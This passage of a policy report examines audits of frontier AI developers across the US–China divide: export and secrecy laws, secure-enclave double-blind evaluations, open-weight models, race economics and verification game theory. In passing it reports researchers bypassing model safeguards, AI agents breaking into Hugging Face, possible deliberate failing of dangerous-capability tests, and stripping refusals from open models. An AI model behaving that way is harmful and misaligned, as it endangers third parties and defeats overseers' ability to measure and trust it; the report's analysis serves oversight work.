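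Test results can also contain dangerous information. If a model explains well how to make a pathogen more infectious, the test record includes the explanation. An intelligence agency could tell from the score alone which model was worth stealing. Testers also need to keep their questions secret, because a developer who has seen them can train the model on the answers.

Companies already accept some of these risks with domestic auditors. Brundage and colleagues recommend nondisclosure agreements, liability for leaks and professional penalties, which work only if someone can punish the auditor. An American company would struggle to punish a Chinese auditor who had returned to China. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 also requires citizens and organisations to support state intelligence work, so the auditor might have to break a nondisclosure agreement if the state asked for information.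 Chinese officials have a similar worry about American auditors, because American courts and federal agencies can compel them to hand over records.

### American export rules

The US Commerce Department treats showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. Letting the person read a document on a screen can be enough. Permanent residents are exempt. A company that let a visiting Chinese engineer read controlled training code in San Francisco would need the same licence as if it had sent the code to China. Much AI technology isn't controlled at present, and the Trump administration does not enforce the one general rule on model weights, which dates from January 2025.

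The department can change this quickly. On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic requiring a licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could have access to its Mythos and Fable models. The order covered even Anthropic's foreign staff in the United States, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. Reuters (2026), which saw the letter, reported that officials feared military intelligence services in China or Russia might use the models. According to press reports that Mayer Brown summarises, officials acted after an American company told them that researchers had bypassed the safeguards and gained access to the models' full hacking abilities.

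The order also treated remote use of a model as an export. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department had advised companies that using software over the internet, without receiving its code, was not an export. If the June order's interpretation held, even a level 1 audit in which a foreigner types questions and reads the answers could need a licence. Mayer Brown questioned whether the department had this power, since Congress was still considering a bill to grant it. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

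On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the restrictions on Mythos 5, and four days later it withdrew all the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Lutnick's announcement, reported in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, also explicitly lifted the deemed-export requirement. Lutnick said officials had re-examined the risk of the two models reaching the wrong users, but he did not say that the department lacked the power to impose such an order. The department normally sends such orders in private letters, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains, so a foreign audit team might learn of the next one only when its access stopped.

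US allies have also had trouble getting access to American models. The June order cut off cyber defenders in partner countries, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the British institute. According to the Financial Times, as reported in TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, no developer had previously withheld a major model from the institute before launch. Later that month Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, described reports that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from the institute until American officials had tested them. The institute later tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, so no lasting ban followed. Dong, the Tsinghua scholar,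 had complained in August that access to American models depends more on "geopolitical camps" than on safety records. The British experience suggests that even US allies can't always count on access.

### Chinese data, secrets and export rules

China's Data Security Law of 2021 ranks data by how much harm a leak could do to the country. Companies generally need a government security assessment before they send "important data" abroad. The cyberspace regulator defines the term broadly, as information whose leak may endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). A large model's training data could easily include such information. The law also forbids anyone in China to give data stored there to a foreign court or law enforcement agency without official approval.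 It doesn't mention private auditors, but giving data to an auditor who reported to the US Commerce Department, as the FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers would, might come close to breaking this rule.

The State Secrets Law is harder for an auditor to plan around because its boundaries are vague. It covers science, technology and the economy as well as defence. A 2024 revision also protects "work secrets", which is information held by government bodies that is not a state secret but could do harm if leaked. Giving state secrets to a foreign organisation is a serious crime. If a foreign auditor asked a Chinese engineer about a model built for a ministry, the engineer would be wise to say nothing, even if the answer was not secret, and the auditor could not tell whether the engineer was being cautious or concealing a problem.

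On 16 October 2026 the Chinese government proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its export-control catalogue. The catalogue has one list of technologies that nobody may export and a longer list of restricted technologies, according to a translation by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre (*Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export*, 2025). The draft would ban exports of AI agents designed for defence or critical infrastructure, and of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, according to KSAT's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (2026).

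For other leading models the company would need a licence. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), the licence would cover weights, key saved versions from training, source code, architecture and techniques for more efficient training. A level 3 auditor would ask for nearly all of these. ChinaTalk reports that the rule would apply to models that were trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, have at least two trillion parameters, or rank in the world's top ten on measures such as performance or safety. The Straits Times gives a narrower account, in which the size and ranking thresholds apply to models trained on important data. By ChinaTalk's count in October, no released Chinese model had reached the computing threshold and four had reached the size threshold.

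It is unclear whether an audit would count as an export. Companies already have to register exports of these technologies while the draft is pending. The named triggers are selling the technology, licensing it or passing control of it to a foreign owner, although the commerce ministry can add others. Showing files to an auditor isn't a named trigger, but the registration form covers exports made without a contract and the technology's secrecy grade. The ministry has promised automatic licences for some joint research and for work on international standards, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. A joint testing project might qualify, but an American inspection of a Chinese developer's offices would be much harder to fit under either description.

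### Ways to let an auditor see less

The simplest protection is to have auditors work at the company, on its own devices, as METR and Redwood Research did at OpenAI in the summer. The company can then stop them copying files and record what they open. This protects weights well, since nobody can memorise two trillion numbers, but it protects training methods poorly because auditors can remember the documents they read. It also doesn't solve the deemed-export problem, since reading counts as an export.

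Companies negotiating a merger often appoint a "clean team", a few people who may read the other side's secrets but take no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues suggest adapting this to AI audits. A small team could read the most sensitive files and give its colleagues only a conclusion, or several teams could each examine one part of the company so that nobody saw the whole. Sensitive details would stay hidden from most of the auditing organisation and from the government it reported to. But that government would have to trust auditors who couldn't show it their evidence, and the company would have to believe that none of them worked for an intelligence service. Washington and Beijing would find these conditions much harder to accept than merging companies do.

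An auditor with black-box access sees only the model's answers to its questions. This keeps the weights and training methods secret, but the company can see the questions. Companies often promise not to keep them, but Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, doubt that promises are enough, because test material can reach training data by accident. They cite a 2024 study that found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of 31 models. The auditor also can't be sure which model is answering, so a company that recognised a foreign tester could send the questions to a more restrained version.

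### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave addresses both problems by letting the auditor test the model without seeing its weights or revealing the questions to the company. It is a protected part of a processor that encrypts whatever it is working on, so that even the owner of the computer can't read it. Each chip uses secret numbers built in by the manufacturer to sign a fingerprint of the software it is running. Before sending anything, the company and the auditor each check that the fingerprint matches software they have approved. The company then sends in its encrypted model, and the auditor sends in its encrypted questions. The enclave runs the test, releases the type of result they agreed on, and shuts down.

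OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds software for working with data its owners won't hand over, tried this in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes the steps. Each side first posted a dummy version of its secret material, so a researcher could write the test program without seeing the real material. Both sides then read and approved the program. An enclave on Microsoft's cloud ran it and sent the result only to the researcher who had started the test.

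The trial was small, and neither organisation had a real secret at risk. GPT-2, a public model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's secret models, and five rows of a biology dataset stood in for the institute's confidential questions. The researcher could see the model's full architecture, which a company would normally want to hide. Creating and approving the test took 28 minutes with everyone on the same call, and little more than one of those minutes was computing time. The pilot was still a useful rehearsal of how two organisations might agree on a test.

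On 27 August, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that outsiders had tested Google's proprietary model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in an enclave without seeing its weights, and that Google hadn't seen their questions. The testers were Singapore's AI Safety Institute and AVERI, the American auditing research institute where Brundage works. AVERI's questions, which no model had been given before, covered dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Singapore's were meant to draw out content that would be harmful in the local context.

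*Double Blind Evals*, the technical report on these tests, openly acknowledges their gaps, although about half of its writers work at Google. AVERI couldn't inspect all of the code that ran Gemini because some of it was proprietary, but agreed to go ahead anyway. Outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm that it matched the published source code. Google's own services signed and checked the fingerprint on Google's cloud. The test also ran on a single graphics chip, whereas the largest models need many, and the pattern of messages between chips can reveal information about a model.

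These gaps are probably tolerable between Google and AVERI. Rival states face a deeper problem, because an enclave's owner and the chip's manufacturer could together break the enclave's protection. Trask and colleagues call that protection strong only if users trust that the two have too little incentive to collude, but a government might order both to do so. Both pilots used American processors in American clouds. A Chinese auditor would therefore have to trust companies under US jurisdiction, and an American developer would be very unlikely to put its weights on a Chinese chip. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it, and jointly designed checks on chips might one day reduce this dependence.

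Enclaves also leave dangerous answers exposed. In the Google pilot, AVERI's staff decrypted and read the model's answers. To keep a pathogen recipe from a foreign auditor, software inside the enclave would have to grade the answers and release only a score. Such software often disagreed with human reviewers in the international agent tests. An enclave also covers only the test, so auditors can't use it to interview engineers or learn about models the company chose not to send.

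CAISI has a research project with OpenMined on tests that protect both developers and owners of sensitive data. But even with a perfect secure enclave, a foreigner who received only a test score might still need an export licence if Washington again treated remote access as an export.

### Open-weight models

Many leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, which removes much of the secrecy problem. Anyone can run such a model on their own computers, so the developer never sees the test questions. Outsiders can also study the model's internal activity and retrain it to see what it does without safeguards. Developers of closed models rarely allow this. Independent researchers did safety work of this kind on DeepSeek's R1, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). Foreign testers should face few legal obstacles, since American export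 rules generally exempt published technology and China's October draft would do the same.

An audit needs more than a model's weights. ChinaTalk points out that open-weight developers keep their training data and code private. Outsiders therefore can't readily tell whether a developer taught its model to fail a biology test while leaving the knowledge in place. They could check how dangerous the model is, but without the company's test records they can't verify its claim that it tested for danger before release. They also can't examine the developer's unreleased models or how well it protects them from theft.

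An auditor can confirm that a published open-weight model refuses dangerous requests, but that finding applies only to unmodified copies. Users can switch off separate filters and retrain the model until it stops refusing, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* counts thousands of text models that people have modified in this way. The developer can't recall the copies or monitor how people use them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that attackers may use an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. An audit of an open-weight model is therefore more useful if it measures how much harm the model could do without its safeguards.

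Brundage and colleagues designed their framework for closed models and say that only part of it applies to open ones, because access, safeguards and company governance work differently. Someone testing an open model with its weights has some of the model access a level 3 auditor would have, but may know less about the company than a level 1 auditor who has read its internal statements. Calling such a test "level 3" would therefore mislead a foreign government.

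Auditors can do the most good before release, while the developer can still withhold the model. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends giving them full access at that stage and then releasing the model to progressively larger groups. But until the weights are published, they are as secret as those of any closed model. Under China's draft, a developer with a large enough model might need an export licence to show the weights to an American auditor, and the exemption for public technology would apply only once anyone could download them.

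## Competitive cost and the level playing field

Even if audits exposed no secrets, a developer would still have a commercial reason to resist them, because an unaudited competitor could overtake it while it waited for the auditor. People who worry about this want a level playing field, in which competitors bear comparable safety obligations so that none loses ground by complying. People in Washington usually worry about China, while those in Beijing worry about the United States, which has most of the world's AI computing power and restricts China's access to the best chips.

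### Fees, staff, know-how and time

Audit fees matter least to large companies like Anthropic. Brundage and colleagues estimated that even the most thorough audit would cost several million dollars a year, and Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public in November. Real contracts may cost far more. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. A start-up couldn't pay $200 million a year, so fees that high would favor large companies over small ones more than they would favor one country over another.

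Staff time is a larger burden, because the people who can answer an auditor's questions are often building the next model. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic first moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security and monitoring, and is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. Most of them will do safety work rather than deal with auditors, but a company that could fail an audit would have to do that work anyway.

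The monetary value of leaked know-how is hard to estimate. If a leaked training method saves a competitor three months, the developer loses roughly three months of its lead, as it would from a delay of that length.

Lost time is the main disadvantage for a leading company. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he called the delay of at least six weeks substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also held back the first version of Claude for about six months, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. Amodei said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* that holding it back had "real commercial consequences".

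If a developer with annual sales of $50 billion released a model six weeks late and sold 10% less during those weeks, it would lose nearly $600 million in sales. That is about a hundred times the fee for a thorough audit, based on Brundage and colleagues' figures.

An audit doesn't have to cause a delay. METR's 11-week study of Anthropic ran alongside the company's normal work, and Anthropic finished training three models in roughly the same months. Delay comes when a company has to wait for the auditor's verdict or fix what the auditor finds. Investors didn't seem to mind Anthropic's six-week delay, since its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though one day's trading is weak evidence.

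Commentators disagree about the total. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts safety testing at 0.1% to 0.2% of the cost of training a model. Its author raised this to 1% or 2% after people at AI companies suggested multiplying by ten to allow for complexity, personnel and delay. On the blog Strange Loop Canon, a critic objected that "coordination friction" slows everything an organisation tries, and the author replied that the factor of ten already included this, but neither had measured it. A percentage of training cost is also the wrong measure for a company with a rival close behind, because a six-week delay might barely affect its lead or erase it.

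### Amodei's plan and its reception

The idea of slowing down together became mainstream on 12 September 2026, when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that AI companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. His reasons were that AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their successors, and that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face might have caused a catastrophe if they had been more capable. He wants companies to keep training models, but to take enough time to make them safe and let outside evaluators confirm that they have.

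Amodei proposed three steps, which he said need not happen strictly in order:

1. Every frontier company gives a permanent team of outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its competitors did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible.

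He called the embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise to slow down, so the plan depends on something close to an audit.

Amodei also ranked possible agreements with China by difficulty, according to the Associated Press' *The problem with slowing down AI*. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as helping to make biological weapons. The next easiest would test models before release for acute risks such as cyberattacks, perhaps through a global standards body. A "speed limit" on AI that improves itself would be harder. He compared it to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each side its deterrent, and argued that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage. The hardest would be a substantial slowdown of all AI development, or a pause.

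Altman agreed that the industry should slow down and promised evaluators of his own. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops frontier models, wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Altman acknowledged that safety work and monitoring "have significant costs" and said American competitive pressure was no excuse for recklessness. In July more than 1,300 people at frontier companies, including some of Altman's and Musk's employees, had gone further and asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, a Washington think tank.

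Trump refused the next day. He told reporters in Ireland that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way because "whoever wins AI wins", according to Business Day's *Trump dismisses ‘very negative forces’ warning over AI risks* (2026). The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reports that he then called the warnings "a hoax" in a phone call to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who was on stage at a conference. Two weeks later he signed the White House Accord, accepting at least voluntary outside scrutiny although he had rejected a slower pace.

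Beijing objected to the part of the essay about China, in which Amodei warned against a Chinese lead and asked Washington to keep its restrictions on chip sales. Guo Jiakun, the foreign ministry spokesperson, replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance. The state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026). *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) noted that the head of China's Ministry of State Security had just published an article in which he accused "certain nations" of using their lead in AI to hold back other countries, but also called for faster work on a system for managing AI's security risks.

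### "Not unless China does"

Trump's remark is a short form of the most common American objection to binding audits. Spelled out, it has four premises and a conclusion:

- A Chinese lead in AI would be dangerous for the United States.
- The American lead is small enough to lose.
- Binding audits would slow American companies enough to lose it.
- Chinese companies would not bear comparable duties.
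- The United States should therefore accept binding audits only if China does too.

Amodei, Trump and Bessent all believe that a Chinese lead would be dangerous. House Speaker Mike Johnson, who wants "some guardrails", also called losing the edge to China a national security threat, according to Associated Press' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*. But a lead doesn't protect a country from its own companies' accidents, and an American developer's agents attacked Hugging Face. Someone who believes a Chinese lead would be dangerous still has to weigh that danger against the danger of accidents at home.

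The premise that the American lead is small is, on balance, sound. Amodei says American models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind, and in January Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, put China about six months behind, according to eWeek's *Anthropic CEO*. The American advantage in computing power is much larger. The United States has 74% of the world's total, according to a White House report that Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, cites from Fortune. Chinese companies partly make up for this through efficiency. Their models can do about 75% of the engineering tasks that one measurement platform tracks, at about a fifth of the cost, though American models are still better at the hardest ones. Theft could make the real lead shorter than any of these estimates. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress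 saves us from AI disaster*, thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing the weights of American models.

The claim that audits would hand over the lead is weaker, and it depends on what the audit delays. A six-week delay would use up between 12% and 23% of a lead of six to 12 months. Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, suggests a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. That would use up a third to a half of a six-month lead. A company that lost six weeks on each of four successive models would end up almost six months behind its original schedule. But these calculations apply only if nobody can work on the next model during the wait. If an auditor delays only the public release, the company loses sales but its researchers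 can keep working on the next model.

Amodei accepts that American companies can slow down only as far as their lead allows. This is a fair argument against rules that stop training for months, but not against auditors who work alongside the staff.

The premise that Chinese companies face lighter duties is only partly right. They must already meet filing rules before launch, while no US federal law requires an audit. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) reported in July that China was also moving towards keeping its most capable models closed and limiting them to approved users. However, the Chinese filing test mostly concerns political content, so if Congress passed the FRONTIER Act and Beijing changed nothing, American companies would face heavier duties on the dangers that matter most to both countries.

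MacCarthy's remedy is to hold every model on the American market to the same requirements. A neutral body would write the standards, and authorised auditors would test models against them. Cloud providers and sites such as Hugging Face could host foreign open-weight models only after the models had passed. Developers would then compete for customers in the United States under the same rules, much as they do in Europe under the EU's rules, and this would not require Beijing's consent. The requirements would not affect models that Chinese companies or the Chinese army use only at home, which worry Washington most.

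American voters seem more willing than the president to put AI safety ahead of speed. According to Wiblin, four in five, including almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if the rules slow development. He also expects chip controls, which have support in both parties, to strengthen the American position if the United States ever seeks a treaty.

### Chip controls and copied models

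Chinese officials make a similar argument. They say that the United States already has a competitive advantage and that audits would preserve it.

The main grievance is Washington's restrictions on selling China the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to this technology the most significant controllable factor that could let the Chinese Communist Party close the gap. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei's September essay also asked Washington to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. Amodei expects these measures to widen the American lead over the next three to five years and make limits easier to negotiate later, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. In May, Anthropic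 argued that enforcing the controls and stopping the copying of models might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

A Chinese negotiator can fairly object that equal duties on unequal competitors preserve the inequality. If both sides agreed to wait three months before training each new model, American companies would still have most of the world's chips afterward. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by Alberto, quotes Global Times describing an attempt to hold China back through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". That description is accurate for the chip controls, since their American supporters openly say they want to keep China behind, but audits don't take chips away from anyone. Amodei made it easy for Beijing to treat audits and chip controls as one policy by asking for both in the same essay.

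The second dispute is about copying. In distillation, a developer trains its model on another model's answers and so cheaply acquires some of that model's abilities. A few days before Amodei's essay appeared, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract abilities from leading American models this way. In Washington's view, American companies pay for research and safety work and Chinese ones take the results. An auditor who could read a Chinese developer's training data might settle some of these accusations, but a company has little reason to invite one when the findings could end up in an FBI advisory.

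The two markets aren't equally open either. MacCarthy notes that China has approved no American model for use there, while American firms such as Airbnb and DoorDash use Chinese ones. American AI companies officially refuse Chinese users. Each government can therefore point to a real inequality and refuse to restrain itself until the other side removes it.

### When cheating pays

How much an audit could help depends on what each government would do if it trusted the other completely. Suppose they agree that no company will train a more powerful model until an auditor has approved the previous one. Each government can keep the agreement or cheat by secretly letting a company skip the audit. The points below are invented, and each side wants as many as possible.

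| Your choice | The other side's choice | Your points if cheating is tempting | Your points if racing alone is frightening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | Keep | 20 | 20 |
| Keep | Cheat | 0 | 0 |
| Cheat | Keep | 30 | 15 |
| Cheat | Cheat | 10 | 10 |

In the column where cheating is tempting, if the other side keeps the agreement, you get 30 points by cheating and 20 by keeping it. If the other side cheats, you get 10 by cheating and 0 by keeping the agreement. You get 10 more points by cheating either way, so both sides cheat and get 10 points each when they could have had 20. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

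An audit that only reveals cheating does not change these numbers, so a government certain of being caught would still cheat if it faced no consequences.

Researchers often model AI races as a game like the one in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), in which two imaginary companies choose each round between safe and unsafe development. Against a safe rival, an unsafe company earns 2.4 points and a safe one earns 1.0. Against an unsafe rival, they earn 2.0 and 0.6. An unsafe company also advances 50% faster. Unsafe development hurts the company only later, through a growing risk of disaster. Both companies earn more per round when both are unsafe than when both are safe, so neither has a reason to regret the race until something goes wrong.

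A penalty can change the choice. Let G be the gain from a violation that nobody detects, L the loss to a cheater who is caught, compared with having kept the agreement, and p the chance of detection. A cheater gains G with probability 1 − p and loses L with probability p, so on average cheating brings

(1 − p) × G − p × L.

Cheating doesn't pay when this is below zero, which happens when p × (G + L) is greater than G, or

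p > G / (G + L).

With G = 10 from the table and a loss of L = 30, p must exceed 10/40, or 25%. At exactly 25%, the cheater's expected gain and expected loss are both 7.5. A fairly unreliable inspector can therefore deter cheating if the penalty is heavy enough.

No court can impose this penalty on the United States or China, so the other side has to, most simply by leaving the agreement. Both sides then drop from 20 points a round to 10, and over three rounds the cheater loses the 30 points in the example. This works only if detection comes early enough. If the cheater already has its more powerful model, it keeps the 10 points it gained by cheating, its net loss falls to 20, and the required detection chance rises to 33%.

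*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models a race in which an unsafe player who is caught loses that round's benefit to its careful rival, but takes the whole final prize if it finishes first. If the prize is large enough, losing a few rounds hardly matters.

The same arithmetic helps explain Amodei's ranking. According to Kumari, he argues that an agreement with China needs either strong verification (a high p) or terms narrow enough that a violation would bring no decisive military advantage (a low G). Neither government would gain much from letting its companies' models help terrorists make biological weapons. If that violation were worth 1 point and L were still 30, a detection chance just above 3% would be enough to deter it. If secretly breaking a worldwide pause were worth 270 points, inspectors would have to catch more than 90% of violations,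 and nobody knows whether they could. If a government believes "whoever wins AI wins," its G is so high that almost no inspection system would deter it or convince it that its rival was deterred.

### When reassurance is enough

Only one number is different in the other column of the table. A government that cheats while its rival keeps the agreement gets 15 points, because it fears that racing ahead alone could produce AI it can't control. It now does better to keep the agreement if its rival does, with 20 points instead of 15, but it still does better to cheat if its rival cheats, with 10 points instead of 0. Both sides prefer mutual restraint, and each will keep the agreement if it is confident enough that the other will.

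The payoffs in the table determine how confident a government must be in the other side before keeping the agreement is its better choice. If q is the probability that the other side keeps the agreement, keeping it yields 20q points on average and cheating yields 15q + 10(1 − q), so keeping it is better when q is above two thirds. An audit that raised a government's confidence from 50% to 80% would therefore change its choice even without a penalty for cheating. If being left behind by a cheating rival scored −20 points instead of 0, the government would need to be 86% sure. Two governments that both want restraint can still end up racing because they suspect each other of cheating.

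A government can also start by keeping the agreement and then copy the other side's last move. *To regulate or not* (2019) examines this strategy in a model of an AI race. The strategy requires each side to know what the other did last, which audits could reveal.

Which game Washington and Beijing are in depends mainly on how bad they think a catastrophe would be compared with losing the race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) maps the possibilities for a leading country and a laggard. Both pause if both fear disaster enough, and both race if neither does. The paper calls one intermediate case Trust, which matches the game of reassurance, and another Subversion, in which the leader wants to pause while the laggard races to close the gap.

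The New Indian Express column *Who gets to set AI's speed?* uses this model to criticise Amodei. It classes his essay as a Subversion document because he assumes that China won't stop and wants export controls to keep it from catching up. According to the column, Subversion ends in the model when the laggard comes to fear a catastrophe more, not when it runs short of chips. It objects that Amodei gives three paragraphs to chips and one sentence to sharing incident data with Beijing. It also points out that a satellite can count missiles, but a data centre training its own successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes.

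The contrast between chips and fear is perhaps too sharp, since chip controls affect the gap between the countries, and that gap helps determine which world they are in. But the point about shared evidence is strong. A credible audit of the Hugging Face break-in, passed on to Beijing, could make Chinese officials more afraid of racing, which no inspection of China would do. Trump's talk of a hoax works in the opposite direction.

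### The case for acting alone

Few people defend a long American pause that China doesn't join. *What If Anthropic Is Right* calls a unilateral pause surrender. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Anthropic said in June that a meaningful slowdown would need several well-resourced developers in several countries to agree. Accepting audits or a short delay without China is a much smaller commitment.

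David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, wrote in an attack on Amodei that a company frightened by its unreleased models should slow down and "stop pretending" it needs anyone's permission. He added that caution also serves companies' own interests, because they face huge legal liability if their products enable a damaging cyberattack. He is right that a single company can slow down without permission. OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, and Anthropic's six-week delay was also its own decision.

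A unilateral American slowdown may also hurt competitiveness less than the size of the lead suggests. *America First* argues that if Chinese developers mostly follow what American companies release to the public, slower American releases would slow the Chinese too, so American companies could keep their lead without a treaty. The essay acknowledges that this is speculation, and suggests measuring how much each foreign release depends on the public abilities of American models. Widespread distillation would support the argument. However, independent research would be a natural Chinese response, and China's open models are already popular. Companies can also use part of any delay to improve security, as Anthropic intends to do with its own, which helps protect their lead by making their weights harder to steal.

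Amodei also argues that competition can spread responsible practices, a process he calls a race to the top. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of such a practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies often become interested in it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but thinks Anthropic's standards are still woefully inadequate and notes that the company is also racing towards superintelligence. Embedded evaluators spread from Anthropic to OpenAI within about two months, though in a weaker form. No Chinese developer appears to have followed yet.

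Going first could also help persuade Beijing, if both governments prefer mutual restraint. An American company that publishes an unflattering audit gives Chinese officials some evidence that American safety promises are sincere, and it can do so without waiting for a treaty. If China would race regardless, the company has lost some time but gained whatever safety the audit brought.

### Antitrust limits on slowing down together

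Companies that agree to slow down together risk violating the Sherman Act, the American law against agreements that restrain trade. The law firm Holland & Knight's briefing *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that courts treat some agreements between competitors as illegal regardless of their effects. These include agreements whose only purpose is to limit output, and a promise by rival developers to improve their models more slowly could look like one. If a court treated it that way, a safety motive would probably not make it legal. Courts judge other agreements by weighing their benefits to competition against the harm, which would give the companies a better chance.

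The wording and form of the agreement therefore matter. Companies that invest together in safety research but set their own timetables face less legal risk than companies that agree on a speed of development, though existing law protects joint research only in part. A company can let evaluators into its own offices without any agreement with a competitor, which is one reason Anthropic could start with that step at once.

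Amodei asked for government mediation or an antitrust waiver, which Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, describes as a way to let competing developers discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for a waiver before working on safety. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom, but objects that Anthropic is winning the race and shouldn't set its speed. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, raised a similar objection at the international level, writing that a handful of companies in one country would be deciding how fast the technology should advance for everyone.

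Critics also question the auditors' independence. The American Conservative points out that METR gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, the sister of CEO Dario Amodei. METR takes no payment from AI companies, and its autumn report on Anthropic was unflattering. But a competitor that had to accept METR's findings, or a Chinese official reading them, would want to know about the connection.

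A law that bound every American frontier company would avoid most of the antitrust problem, because the companies would be obeying a rule instead of making a deal. It would also cover companies that refused to cooperate, which is why Amodei prefers regulation to voluntary agreements. Trump could veto such a law, though. Until one passes, companies could agree on how to audit with less antitrust risk than on how fast to build, and each could decide for itself what to do about the results. If Chinese experts had helped write a common audit method, Beijing would probably object to it less than to a speed limit set by American companies under an American waiver, which would look very much like the "regulatory monopolies" that Global Times complained about.

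## Checking that a state keeps an AI agreement

An agreement deters cheating only if each government expects the other to detect violations. Company audits alone can't create that expectation, because the government being checked issues the auditors' visas, regulates the power grid and can jail an engineer who talks to foreigners. Security designers usually assume that at least one party, such as the chip designer or the cloud provider, is honest. Baker and colleagues drop that assumption, because a determined government could make designers, manufacturers, cloud providers and users all work against the inspector.

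A state may also have data centres it has never declared. An auditor can compare a company's statements with its electricity bills and bank records. But when a government says it has trained no other AI models, inspectors have to rule out training anywhere in its territory, and perhaps on chips it rents abroad.

Blame is also harder to assign. If inspectors found a banned training run at a private company, the home government could say it hadn't known. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring each government to report violations on its own territory. A government should notice these violations before foreign inspectors do, so failing to report one would suggest that it was involved.

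### Turning a goal into a claim

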